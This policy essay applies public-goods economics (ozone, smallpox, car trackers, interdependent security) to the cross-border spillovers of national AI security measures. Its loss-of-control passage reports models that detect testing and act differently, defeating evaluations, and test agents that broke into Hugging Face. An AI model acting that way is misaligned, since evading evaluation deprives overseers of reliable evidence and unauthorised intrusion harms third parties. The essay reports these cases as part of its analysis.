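# How national AI security measures help other countries, and when rivals can cooperate

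## How a country's AI security measures affect other countries

A national AI security measure is a law, policy or state-backed practice that a government adopts to protect its own country from harm involving artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include requiring developers to test a model for hacking ability before they release it, publicly funding the search for flaws in hospital software, and limiting who may buy the chips that companies use to train models. Because models, software and attackers cross borders easily, these measures may also protect people in other countries or put them in more danger.

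Economists call a side effect of this kind an externality, meaning an effect of an action on people who took no part in it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, gives two standard examples. A factory owner who does not pay for the medical bills that smoke causes neighbours will produce more smoke than if the factory had to pay them. The smoke is a negative externality. A company that funds research pays the whole cost, while other companies use the findings for free. Their gain is a positive externality, and because the company cannot charge for it, the company does less research than would be worth doing.

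A spillover is the effect, good or bad, that a national measure has on other countries. A government can help other countries even when it only means to protect its own, much as a parent who vaccinates a child against measles also protects other children. The vaccinated child is much less likely to carry measles into a classroom, so a classmate's newborn sister, who is too young for the vaccine, is safer too.

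When enough families vaccinate, measles stops circulating, and even people who did nothing to stop it benefit. Worldwide, the absence of measles is a global public good, meaning a benefit that nobody can withhold from any country and that one country's use does not reduce for the others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutes, gives a stable climate and a low risk of world war as further examples. Both conditions must hold, so a satellite network doesn't qualify, because its owner can shut others out, and neither do ocean fish, because a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the rest.

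AI safety is only partly a public good. A world in which AI systems do not take down power grids would be a public good in the full sense. But a country can keep many of the means of achieving it to itself, such as testing tools, computing power and people who know how to use them. Blomquist and colleagues point out that it may want to, because some of these also help to build more powerful AI.

### Who can act

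A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Very few companies can build one, and nearly all of them are in the United States and China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, cites a count in which 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so the count probably understates how concentrated frontier development is. The cost of training is much of the reason for this concentration. If costs keep rising at their recent rate, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion each by 2027. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, also places the two countries far ahead of everyone else.

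The systems these models can damage are spread across many countries. Hospitals in Portugal and Kenya run many of the same operating systems as hospitals in Ohio. Applications in health care, finance and education around the world also rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can affect many countries at once. The US and Chinese governments can regulate how companies develop these models, while most other governments can regulate only how people use them and must live with whatever the US and China decide.

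The two governments' hold on the technology is also temporary. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download and run. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. An ability that a company now keeps on its own servers may therefore be available for anyone to run within about a year.

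Companies' concern for their reputations may not be enough to make AI safe without government intervention. The *International AI Safety Report* treats the problem as a market failure, like factory pollution. Much of the harm from an AI system falls on third parties, and where it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, the developer has little reason to spend money preventing it. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a company that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to one that does not. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues found little evidence on whether these work over the long term. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, warns that without clear liability law, the costs of misuse and misbehaving models could become "national security externalities", which fall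 on the public instead of the developer.

National law can close that gap, but only within a country's borders. A government that makes its companies answer for harm to its own citizens has no automatic reason to consider harm to foreigners, just as the companies had no automatic reason to consider harm to bystanders. States can also free-ride as companies do in Blomquist and colleagues' account, since each state can benefit from the others' spending on safety without matching it. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling safety everybody's responsibility may let the few companies and states with real leverage avoid responsibility.

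### Cyberattack and loss of control

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, the attacker uses AI for some of the work of breaking into a computer system, such as finding a flaw or writing the code that exploits it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Stronger signs of an increase appeared in the autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers combining cheap open models with hacking software designed for testing defences (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).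 Neither warning proves that attacks overall have increased, because AI-assisted attacks would become more common even if existing attackers simply switched to AI. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses was new. Borders give little protection because attackers are exploiting old flaws in products that organisations everywhere still use, and the attacker, the model, the rented server and the victim can be in four different countries.

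Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The evidence so far includes more warnings than damage. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that models able to undermine control are already a major practical problem for safety testing. Some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and the testing group Apollo Research concluded for this reason that its evaluations of one Claude model could not give reliable evidence of the model's real aims. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise AI, which makes the supervision harder for people to check. RAND, an American research institute, expects misbehaving AI to become a permanent part of national and even global risk. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An agent that gets onto the internet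 can reach computers in any country. A model can also do harm abroad without escaping, because companies routinely sell models in countries that had no say in their development.

A cyberattack has an attacker, but loss of control can happen without anyone intending it. This difference affects almost every judgement about policy. An attacker may give up on a well-defended target and pick a weaker one, and may work for a government that welcomes the result.

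### How a domestic measure reaches foreigners

A country's AI security measures help other countries most directly by limiting proliferation, the spread of powerful AI models, or the means to build them, to more actors. If a government makes its developers guard a model so well that thieves cannot copy it, criminals in every country go without that model, and the government does not need to know whom they would have attacked. The Singapore Consensus describes the risks of open-weight models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released", and users can remove the built-in safeguards fairly easily. A developer that withholds its model therefore protects other countries only until another developer releases one as good, and that release cannot be undone. The economist Scott Barrett classifies public goods by whose effort determines the outcome, and in this case the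 least careful country can undo the work of the rest.

When a government pays for a search that finds a flaw in widely used software, the program's maintainers publish one fix for all users, including those abroad. There is no practical way to repair only the British copies. Foreign users still have to install the update to benefit from it. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that big vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on which much of the internet runs, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in the month before. AI is driving much of this patching. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put the rise in flaws found in some critical software at over 1,000% after new models arrived.

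Knowledge and rules are the slowest route, since they protect people abroad only when other governments or companies choose to adopt them. This has happened in other industries. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led the United States to tighten safety at home, and Blomquist and colleagues link such domestic reforms to later international standards. They find the same pattern in aviation and in food safety, where contamination outbreaks first led to local responses. These efforts did not need a treaty to begin. Rivals can also share this kind of knowledge. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information.

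AI does not fit this precedent neatly. A government can freely publish advice on how to report an incident, because it gives a competitor almost no advantage. But research into how a model works internally may help engineers build stronger models as well as help supervisors catch bad behaviour. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Because of it, a government may hold back the knowledge that other countries most want.

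### What to ask about a measure

Calling a measure "good for the world" usually combines several questions that are better answered separately. The first is whether the country would act anyway. Let *b* be what the measure is worth to the country that takes it, *c* what that country gives up to take it, and *s* the spillover, or the sum of its effects on everyone else. A government looking after its own interests acts when *b* > *c*, regardless of *s*.

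Then comes whether the act helps or harms others, which is the question of whether *s* is positive or negative. The world as a whole gains when *b* + *s* > *c*. Some invented figures show how far the two tests can come apart, with the cost fixed at 10:

| Worth at home (*b*) | Effect abroad (*s*) | Does the country act alone? | Net result for the world if it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | +40 | Yes | +45 |
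| 6 | +40 | No | +36 |
| 15 | −20 | Yes | −15 |

The first row corresponds to the vaccinating parent. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for states with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. The third row corresponds to the factory owner, and shows that a country can reliably act in its own interest and still harm others. For real AI measures, analysts can seldom estimate more than the sign and rough size of *b* and *s*. Even when the total is positive, some countries can be worse off, as when a measure makes ten countries safer but sends the attackers to an eleventh.

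That should come before asking whether an agreement is needed to achieve more. An agreement is clearly needed in the second row, because the measure is worth having and no country will take it alone. In the third row, an agreement would have to restrain the country instead of encouraging it. In the first row, self-interest may produce the right measure but too little of it. A government that funds software repairs for its own sake will stop when the next million spent saves less than a million at home, even if it would have saved ten million abroad. An agreement could be useful for funding those additional repairs.

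International agreements also have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report* lists lost sovereignty, fewer chances to try out different rules, and long negotiations between countries that want different things. Blomquist and colleagues point out that diplomats waste effort on an agreement for something that individual organisations can do well by themselves. Countries can also cooperate without adopting identical rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI safeguards could fail, accepts that national rules will differ and focuses on the gaps between them, where a company builds a model under one country's law and people use it under another's.

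## Would a country take the measure for its own sake?

A government that considers only its own interests takes a measure if the measure is worth more at home than it costs. Suppose a measure costs a country 100 and is worth 300 to everyone else. If it is worth 120 at home, the country takes it alone. If it is worth 60 at home, the country would lose 40 by acting, so it does nothing, and the world misses a gain of 260 (60 + 300 − 100).

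When the measure is worth only 60 at home, other countries could pay for it, and any payment between 40 and 300 would leave both sides better off. A single neighbour that stood to gain the whole 300 would probably pay. But if thirty countries each stood to gain 10, none of them would cover the missing 40 by itself, and each would prefer that the other twenty-nine did. The payment then has the same free-rider problem as the measure. An agreement can help by splitting the bill, or by having each country take a measure that benefits the rest. But it can't make a measure worthwhile if the total benefits fall short of the cost, so if foreigners gained only 30, the country would be right to refuse.

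The benefit at home is fixed in these calculations, but it often depends on what other countries are doing and how their efforts combine.

### How countries' efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities. In the first, the smallest contribution determines the amount. If each farmer on a low-lying island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. In the second, the largest contribution does, as when several laboratories look for the same cure and one success is enough.

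Scott Barrett applied this way of thinking to countries. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, calls a global public good a single best effort if one country can supply it, a weakest link if it depends on the country that does least, and an aggregate effort if it depends on what all countries do together. Barrett adds mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do. Suppose that country A puts in 9 units of effort, B puts in 5 and C puts in 2:

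| Type | Amount of the good | If C doubles its effort to 4 | If A stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Aggregate effort | 16 | 18 | 7 |

In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) gives a missile system that could deflect an asteroid as an example of a single best effort. One country can build it and all countries benefit, and the builder's own survival is enough to justify the cost. But if several countries could build it, each has a reason to wait for another to do so. Hirshleifer expected free-riding to be worst for goods of this type.

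Free-riding should be mildest with a weakest-link good, such as the eradication of polio. C can't rely on A's effort, because C's own effort sets the level of protection for everyone, including C. Anything A does beyond C's level is wasted, so A has more reason to help C than to do more itself. Anomaly criticizes Barrett for ignoring the free-riding that can then arise over who helps C. If A and B would both benefit from a stronger C, each would rather the other paid for it.

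Every contribution to an aggregate-effort good, such as a stable climate, helps a little, and a small country that stops contributing keeps nearly all of the benefit. If every country faces the same temptation, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by holding back, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone contributed.

Mutual restraint resembles a weakest-link good in that one violation may be enough to spoil it, but the incentives are quite different. A country that neglects its vaccinations saves some money but has more disease, whereas one that breaks a ban on a weapon gets a weapon its rivals lack. Restraint is therefore the kind of measure most likely to give a country less than it gives up, unless the country thinks the banned thing would also hurt its owner.

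Laboratory evidence supported Hirshleifer's predictions. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had players contribute one after another under different rules. Players free-rode least when only the smallest contribution counted and most when only the largest did. However, all the players could afford to contribute, and some countries can't.

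### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once widely used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, two scientists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from sunlight that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The protocol was a success of international cooperation, but according to US government figures, the United States had good reason to make the cuts even if no other country did.

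The figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Barrett tabulated them, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reproduces them. The money is in billions of 1985 dollars and covers only benefits and costs to the United States:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
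| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The estimated benefits are very large because the EPA counted skin cancers and cataracts prevented as far ahead as 2165, including more than five million deaths from skin cancer. Sunstein accepts that people can question the figures, and that the EPA perhaps had an interest in making the agreement look desirable. But even if the EPA overstated the benefit of acting alone sixtyfold, the true benefit would still have exceeded the cost. Birdal, in *Political Economy of Environmental Protection*, therefore describes the United States as a "privileged actor", after Olson's "privileged group".

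The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when it accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95%.

The last two rows of the table show why the United States still wanted a treaty. By 2050, American cuts alone would have prevented about a third of the ozone loss expected without them. By 2100, they would have prevented almost none, because growing emissions from other countries, especially developing ones, would have offset the cuts. Acting alone was well worth the $21 billion cost to the United States, but it would mostly have delayed the loss. A measure can easily pass the national test and still leave most of the problem unsolved.

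Other governments knew the same science but reached different conclusions. Britain exported a lot of CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. The European Community wanted only a freeze on emissions, while the United States proposed cuts of 95%. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs, and wanted help with the cost. Sunstein adds that skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people, so some countries had less to gain. The cut was therefore worth making for the United States even if it acted alone, plausibly worth making for some European countries only if others joined, and worth making for many developing countries only if somebody paid.

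A government's decision depends on the benefit it perceives, and perceptions can change quickly. In 1982, members of the American delegation said that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have banned aerosols. Three years later, researchers reported that the ozone over Antarctica had thinned by 40% since 1957. Sunstein also explains the American refusal of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change by perceived costs and benefits. Influential analyses put its cost to the United States far above the benefit, and politicians of both parties believed it was a bad deal, whether or not the analyses were right.

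To bring in reluctant countries, the treaty gave developing countries more time and a fund that started at $400 million, and it banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that the payments did less than people think, because they replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay for cuts in poor countries. The trade sanctions penalized countries that stayed out. Threats of sanctions are often not credible, but this one was, because members had their own reason to carry it out. They worried that CFC production would otherwise move to non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe the trade ban as creating a tipping point, so that once enough countries had joined,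 the rest did better by joining too.

Sunstein and Barrett disagree about how much of this was necessary. Sunstein writes that there was "no incentive to defect", since many countries cut more than the treaty required and did so ahead of schedule. Barrett counts the ozone layer among the problems where free-riding is a serious danger, and notes that when Russia threatened not to comply, the other members threatened to restrict its trade. Sunstein's account fits the United States well, but much less so Russia and the developing countries, whose emissions would have decided the outcome by 2100.

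### Smallpox

In 1967, smallpox still infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed perhaps 2 million of them. Rich countries had eliminated the disease at home but had to keep vaccinating in case a traveller brought it back. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), the official history of the eradication programme, estimates that this protection cost the United States $150.2 million in 1968. Vaccination itself cost $92.8 million, and most of the rest came from days off work and delays to shipping. Nine Americans also died from the vaccine that year.

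The smallpox eradication programme cost about $298 million from 1967 to 1979. Foreign donors and international bodies provided $98 million, and the countries that still had smallpox spent about $200 million. At 1968 prices, the United States could have paid the entire international share and recovered the money within eight months of being able to stop vaccinating. It paid much less than that, and Fenner and colleagues cite an estimate that it recovers its entire contribution every 26 days.

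That comparison uses hindsight, since nobody knew in 1967 that the programme would work, and a campaign against malaria was already failing. Even if American officials had given the programme only a 20% chance of success and counted just ten years of savings, the expected saving would have been about $300 million (0.2 × 10 × $150.2 million), enough to cover the programme's worldwide cost.

Eradication also required every affected country to succeed. In Barrett's model in *Global Disease Eradication*, the share of people who must be immune depends on R₀, the number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune. For polio, R₀ is about six. If five people in six are immune, each patient infects only one other on average, and with any more immunity the disease dies out. The required share is therefore 1 − 1/R₀, or about 83% for polio. The world eradicates the disease only when the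 country with the lowest vaccination rate reaches that share, which makes eradication a weakest-link good.

Hirshleifer's theory predicts little free-riding on a good like that, but Barrett finds that the last country's own benefit from eliminating the disease shrinks as other countries eliminate it, because fewer infected travellers arrive. The benefit to everyone else is then at its greatest, because nobody can stop vaccinating until the last country finishes. That country can end up like the one that gains 60 from a measure costing 100, and somebody else has to give it an incentive to finish.

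For smallpox, the extra cost to such countries was small. D. A. Henderson, who led the eradication programme, argued in a passage quoted in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* that most of them spent little more on eradicating the disease than they had been spending to control it. The test should count only this extra spending, not the whole budget. Foreign money helped provide the vaccine, vehicles and organisation that these countries lacked.

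The global campaign to eradicate smallpox nearly went unfunded. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1958 and promised 25 million doses of vaccine, but in the early 1960s the World Health Organization (WHO) spent only about $0.5 million a year on it. The WHO's members approved the larger programme of 1967 by just two votes, and during its first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Luck also played a part in American support, which the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* traces partly to President Lyndon Johnson's search for a project to mark International Cooperation Year in 1965.

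*The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) estimates that eradicating smallpox brought the world benefits worth more than 400 times the cost. Another paper's estimate is 90 times, which is still very high. Theory suggested that countries would not free-ride on eradication, or on paying for it in countries that couldn't manage it alone. Barrett's conclusion that success "was not inevitable" is hard to square with that theory.

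Fenner and colleagues suggest some reasons. Governments get less thanks for preventing a disease than for treating it, because people who never fall ill don't know whom to thank. Governments also budget three to five years ahead, and most lost interest in smallpox after five or six. The failure to eradicate malaria had made donors wary of eradication in general. One might add that part of the American saving went to employers and shipping companies, while the contributions came out of government budgets. So even when a measure is clearly worth taking for the country as a whole, an analyst should ask whether the department that pays for it will see any of the benefit, and how soon.

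### Sorting AI measures

The types apply to outcomes, so classifying an AI measure starts with stating exactly what outcome it is meant to produce. "Cybersecurity" is too broad to have a type, but finding a particular flaw in a particular program is a single best effort, because once somebody has found the flaw and the maintainers have published a fix, finding it again adds nothing. A country with strong AI companies and many vulnerable hospitals may gain enough from the search to pay for it alone. The few other countries that could do the search then have a reason to leave it to that country.

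If the goal is instead for shared software in general to have few flaws left, no single search will find them all. Searches by different countries add up, except where they overlap, so this is closer to an aggregate effort, and the theory predicts that countries will do too little of it. Installing the fixes mainly protects whoever installs them, so a hospital, for example, has its own reason to update its computers. But if an intruder can get from one hospital's network into the others, the hospital that updates last may be the weakest link for all of them.

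Guarding models against theft is a weakest-link problem as long as several developers have models of similar power. A thief needs only one of them and will probably try the worst-guarded, and anyone can download an open-weight model of the same power without stealing it. Once a comparable model has been stolen or openly released, other countries get little extra protection against misuse by securing their own. They may well secure them anyway, because a developer whose model is stolen also loses a commercial lead, and its country perhaps loses a military one. The benefit of protecting those leads doesn't depend on anyone else's security.

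The type of good also changes when one developer pulls ahead. If a single company has a model a year better than any other, whether thieves get those abilities depends only on that company's security. If the company is American, the US government could protect everyone by making it tighten its defences. When companies elsewhere catch up, the same measure protects the world only if their governments act as well. The ozone case changed in a similar way as the American share of emissions fell. The weakest link is not always decisive, because thieves sometimes fail or pick the wrong target. Better security at the other companies therefore still helps somewhat. Economists call such goods weaker-link goods.

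Safety research is usually an aggregate effort. Many teams contribute findings about how models behave and how to supervise them, and countries that contributed nothing can read the papers. But if the problem of keeping powerful AI under control has one main solution, research is a single best effort, because only one team needs to find it. Every developer then has to use the solution, which is again a weakest-link problem if one uncontrolled system could do worldwide damage. Safety research that also makes models more useful earns money for the country that does it, so it is likely to attract funding without any agreement.

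Restraint means not building or not releasing a system, and the country's main loss is the advantage it gives up. A government may still hold back alone if it thinks the system would escape its control, mainly to protect its own citizens, who would be among the first victims. It is much less likely to hold back alone if it trusts itself to control the system but would not trust a rival with it. If it did hold back and the rival built one anyway, the world would gain only a delay.

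Countries may also disagree about whether such restraint is a public good. Barrett counts bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, but Anomaly objects that many people have no opinion on them or may want what the bans would forbid. The idea of a public good works best for outcomes that everyone readily recognises as beneficial, whatever their moral views. Few governments would dispute that fixing a flaw in hospital software is beneficial. But a government would see a ban on training models above a certain level of ability as beneficial only if it thought the dangers of such models outweighed what they could do for medicine, industry or defence. A government that thought otherwise would see the ban as only a loss, and would not consider itself a free rider for refusing.

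## Does the measure protect other countries or move the danger to them?

Whether a national measure helps or harms other countries depends largely on how the danger moves between them. A computer worm spreads from one network to the next, so a country that keeps it out also stops passing it on. But a criminal gang chooses its victims, and if one country keeps it out, it may attack another instead. A rival government may also suspect that its neighbour's new defences would work as weapons, even if it has little to fear from worms or gangs.

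### Contagion

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. The bomb started its journey in Malta, in a suitcase that changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected the case. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models the problem behind such attacks, which is that an airline has less reason to pay for screening its own passengers' bags if a bomb can still arrive from an airline that doesn't screen. The paper extends the model to computers on a network and flats in one building, and the model also fits countries whose networks connect.

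The simplest version has two parties, here countries A and B. A successful attack causes a country a loss of *L*. A country without protection has a chance *p* of a direct hit. If its neighbour is also unprotected, it has a further chance *q* of being infected by that neighbour. Protection costs *c*. It prevents a direct hit and stops the country from infecting anyone else, but it doesn't stop infection from the neighbour. Two hits do no more damage than one.

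If B is protected, A expects to lose *pL* without protection, so it gains from protecting itself when *c* is below *pL*. If B is unprotected, A expects to lose *c* + *qL* with protection and *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* without it, since an infection adds to the damage only if A has escaped a direct hit. A now gains from protection only when *c* is below *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. This limit is lower because A may pay for protection and still suffer the full loss when B infects it.

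With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *c* = 15, the two limits are 20 and 10, and the cost falls between them. The expected losses are:

| | B protects itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A protects itself | A loses 15, B loses 15 | A loses 65, B loses 20 |
| A does not | A loses 20, B loses 65 | A loses 60, B loses 60 |

If B protects itself, A loses 15 by doing the same and 20 by not, so it protects itself too. If B doesn't, A loses 65 by protecting itself and 60 by not, so it stays unprotected. Both outcomes are stable, since neither country gains by changing course alone, but each loses four times as much when both are unprotected. This is a coordination game, in which each side does best by matching the other, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

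A's protection is worth 10 to A when B has none and 20 when B has some, while B gains 40 or 50 from it. The spillover is positive and larger than the benefit at home. Because A gains less when B is unprotected, a measure can fail the national test simply because the neighbours haven't taken it yet. A may still want to go first. Protecting itself while B is unprotected raises A's expected loss from 60 to 65, but B then does better by protecting itself too, which lowers A's loss to 15.

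Going first doesn't work if protection costs B more. At a cost of 25, B would refuse to protect itself even if A were protected, because protection would save it only 20. A could then persuade B by paying it 6, which would cut A's own total loss, including the payment, from 60 to 21. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the model to unequal parties like these and gives conditions under which some of them tip the others into protecting themselves. The most useful country for an analyst to identify is the one whose protection would change the calculation for the most other countries. It could be a small country if many others' traffic passes through its networks.

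A's incentive to protect itself also depends on how many unprotected neighbours it has. In the airline version, extra airlines spread the risk more thinly because a suitcase can only go to one other airline, but a worm can copy itself to every network it reaches. If each of three unprotected neighbours had a separate 50% chance of infecting A, protection would be worth only 2.5 to A (20 × 0.5³). Kunreuther and Heal find that on a computer network this incentive approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

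The model probably overstates how helpless a protected country is. One airline, El Al, screens bags that arrive from other carriers, and a country can filter some of the traffic that reaches it from abroad. A more serious limitation is that *p* and *q* stay fixed whatever anyone does. That is reasonable for a worm that spreads blindly, but terrorists may change their plans in response to new security, as Kunreuther and Heal acknowledge, and so may hackers.

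### Displacement

An attacker who can choose between targets will pick the one with the highest expected gain, which isn't always the one with the weakest defences. Suppose a gang would make 100 from a bank in country A with a 30% chance of success, or 40 from a hospital in country B with a 60% chance. The expected gain is 30 from the bank and 24 from the hospital, so the gang attacks the bank. If new defences in A cut the chance of success there to 20%, the expected gain from the bank falls to 20, and the gang attacks the hospital instead. A is now safer, but B is in more danger even though nothing in B has changed.

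*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a paper on AI and the cyber arms race, concludes that defenders as a group spend too much on their own protection, because each gains by pushing attackers towards the others. It also argues that they spend too little on pooling the traces that attackers leave in different organisations' systems, which would help all of them but which none can do alone. The paper derives the overspending from how attackers choose targets, but argues for the underspending only by analogy.

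Protection that attackers can't see has a different effect. From 1986, car owners in parts of the United States could buy Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden in the car. When an owner reported a theft, the police switched the transmitter on remotely and followed the signal. They recovered 95% of the stolen cars that had one, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. But thieves couldn't tell which cars had a transmitter, so they had no reason to avoid those cars in particular, and any fall in thefts benefited car owners in general.

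Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, looked for such a fall. Lojack needed the cooperation of local police, so it entered one market at a time and had reached 12 by the end of 1994. This let Ayres and Levitt compare places with and without it. Their data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, and included each city's economy, police and age distribution.

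They estimated that every three trackers in a central city prevented one car theft a year. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), NBER's summary of the study, reports that after the tracker arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles. Crime was changing quickly in those years, so the tracker probably doesn't explain all of the decline. But other crimes barely changed when the tracker arrived, so it's unlikely that the cities were just becoming safer or that car thieves had switched to burglary. Car theft also fell in the rest of the state, though by less, so the thieves hadn't just moved to the suburbs.

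These are large effects for a device that only about 2% of cars carried five years after it entered a market. Professional thieves steal so many cars that they are likely to take one with a tracker sooner or later. If 3% of cars have a tracker, a thief who steals 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of taking at least one that has a tracker (1 − 0.97⁵⁰), according to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides on the study. The signal may then lead the police to the whole theft business. In Los Angeles alone, trackers led to the break-up of 53 workshops that dismantled stolen cars for parts.

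In high-crime areas, one more tracker brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost, but the owner received less than a tenth of them, so car owners bought far too few. Visible protection creates the opposite incentive. People may buy too much of it because part of what they pay for is sending the thief to somebody else.

The same tracker had a different effect in Mexico, where thieves knew which cars carried it. From 2001, Ford installed it free in selected new models in four states, and its dealers advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 and found that the protected cars' risk of theft fell by 48%, or 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by 22 a year, so about 18% of the reduction had moved elsewhere and the other 97 thefts a year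 were prevented. Thefts of other models showed no clear increase, which suggests that thieves wanted parts for particular cars and went wherever those cars were still easy to steal.

A study can easily overstate the benefits of protection. Here, a simple comparison of protected and unprotected states would have credited the programme with preventing 141 thefts a year (119 + 22), although the country as a whole had only 97 fewer. Similarly, a government that compares attacks on itself with attacks on its neighbours may count attacks it has diverted to them as part of the benefit.

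A national AI measure will usually resemble the Mexican programme more than the American one, even if its details are secret. Attackers may not know which power stations have a new intrusion detector, but they will know which country announced that it was installing them. Hidden protection helps foreigners only if it is in products that many countries use, so that attackers can't tell where it is. A measure that gets attackers arrested also helps foreigners, because it stops those attackers from targeting any country.

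Evidence from cybercrime also points to displacement, though less clearly. Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang studied whether enforcing the Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, reduced denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer or network with traffic until it stops working. They used data on 106 countries for 177 days between 2004 and 2008. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017), enforcement reduced attacks by 11.8% on average, and by up to 68.7% in countries that enforced the whole treaty. Attacks increased in countries that didn't enforce it. Countries that joined but opted out of parts of it, such as preserving computer data for foreign investigators, saw no decline, so attackers apparently paid attention to whether police could pursue them across borders. Hui, Kim and Wang concluded that enforcement by only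 some countries would have an "ambiguous at best" effect on cybercrime as a whole.

A British advertising campaign may have slowed the growth of cyberattacks at home without moving them to other countries. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, reports that Britain spent a few thousand pounds on advertisements warning people who searched for such services that they were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. Attacks on other countries were already rising before the campaign, so their continued rise is weak evidence of displacement. The advertisements were meant to deter customers in Britain, who may simply have given up. The effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended. When police shut down the websites, attacks fell considerably, but often only briefly,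 and some customers moved to other sites.

AI could increase or reduce displacement. An attacker with limited time has to choose between targets, so when one country improves its defences, the attacker has more time to attack others. If AI agents let a gang attack every target at once, one country's defences displace fewer attacks, because the other countries are already under attack. But AI also makes it easier to find the next target when an attack fails. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts a surge of attacks on organisations that are slow to update their technology, with serious harm to their customers and to society. Displaced attacks are likely to hit the same organisations, and therefore the countries that have many of them.

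### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) gives bars on the windows as an example of a measure that makes a person safer without alarming anyone except criminals. But the bars may send burglars to a neighbour's house that has none. Jervis argues that states have fewer ways than households to become safer without alarming others. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, even if it has no wish to threaten them. Jervis calls this the security dilemma.

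Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could also raid coasts and cut other countries off from their trade and colonies. Germany knew this, and when it built a powerful navy too, Britain thought that navy was meant to be used against it.

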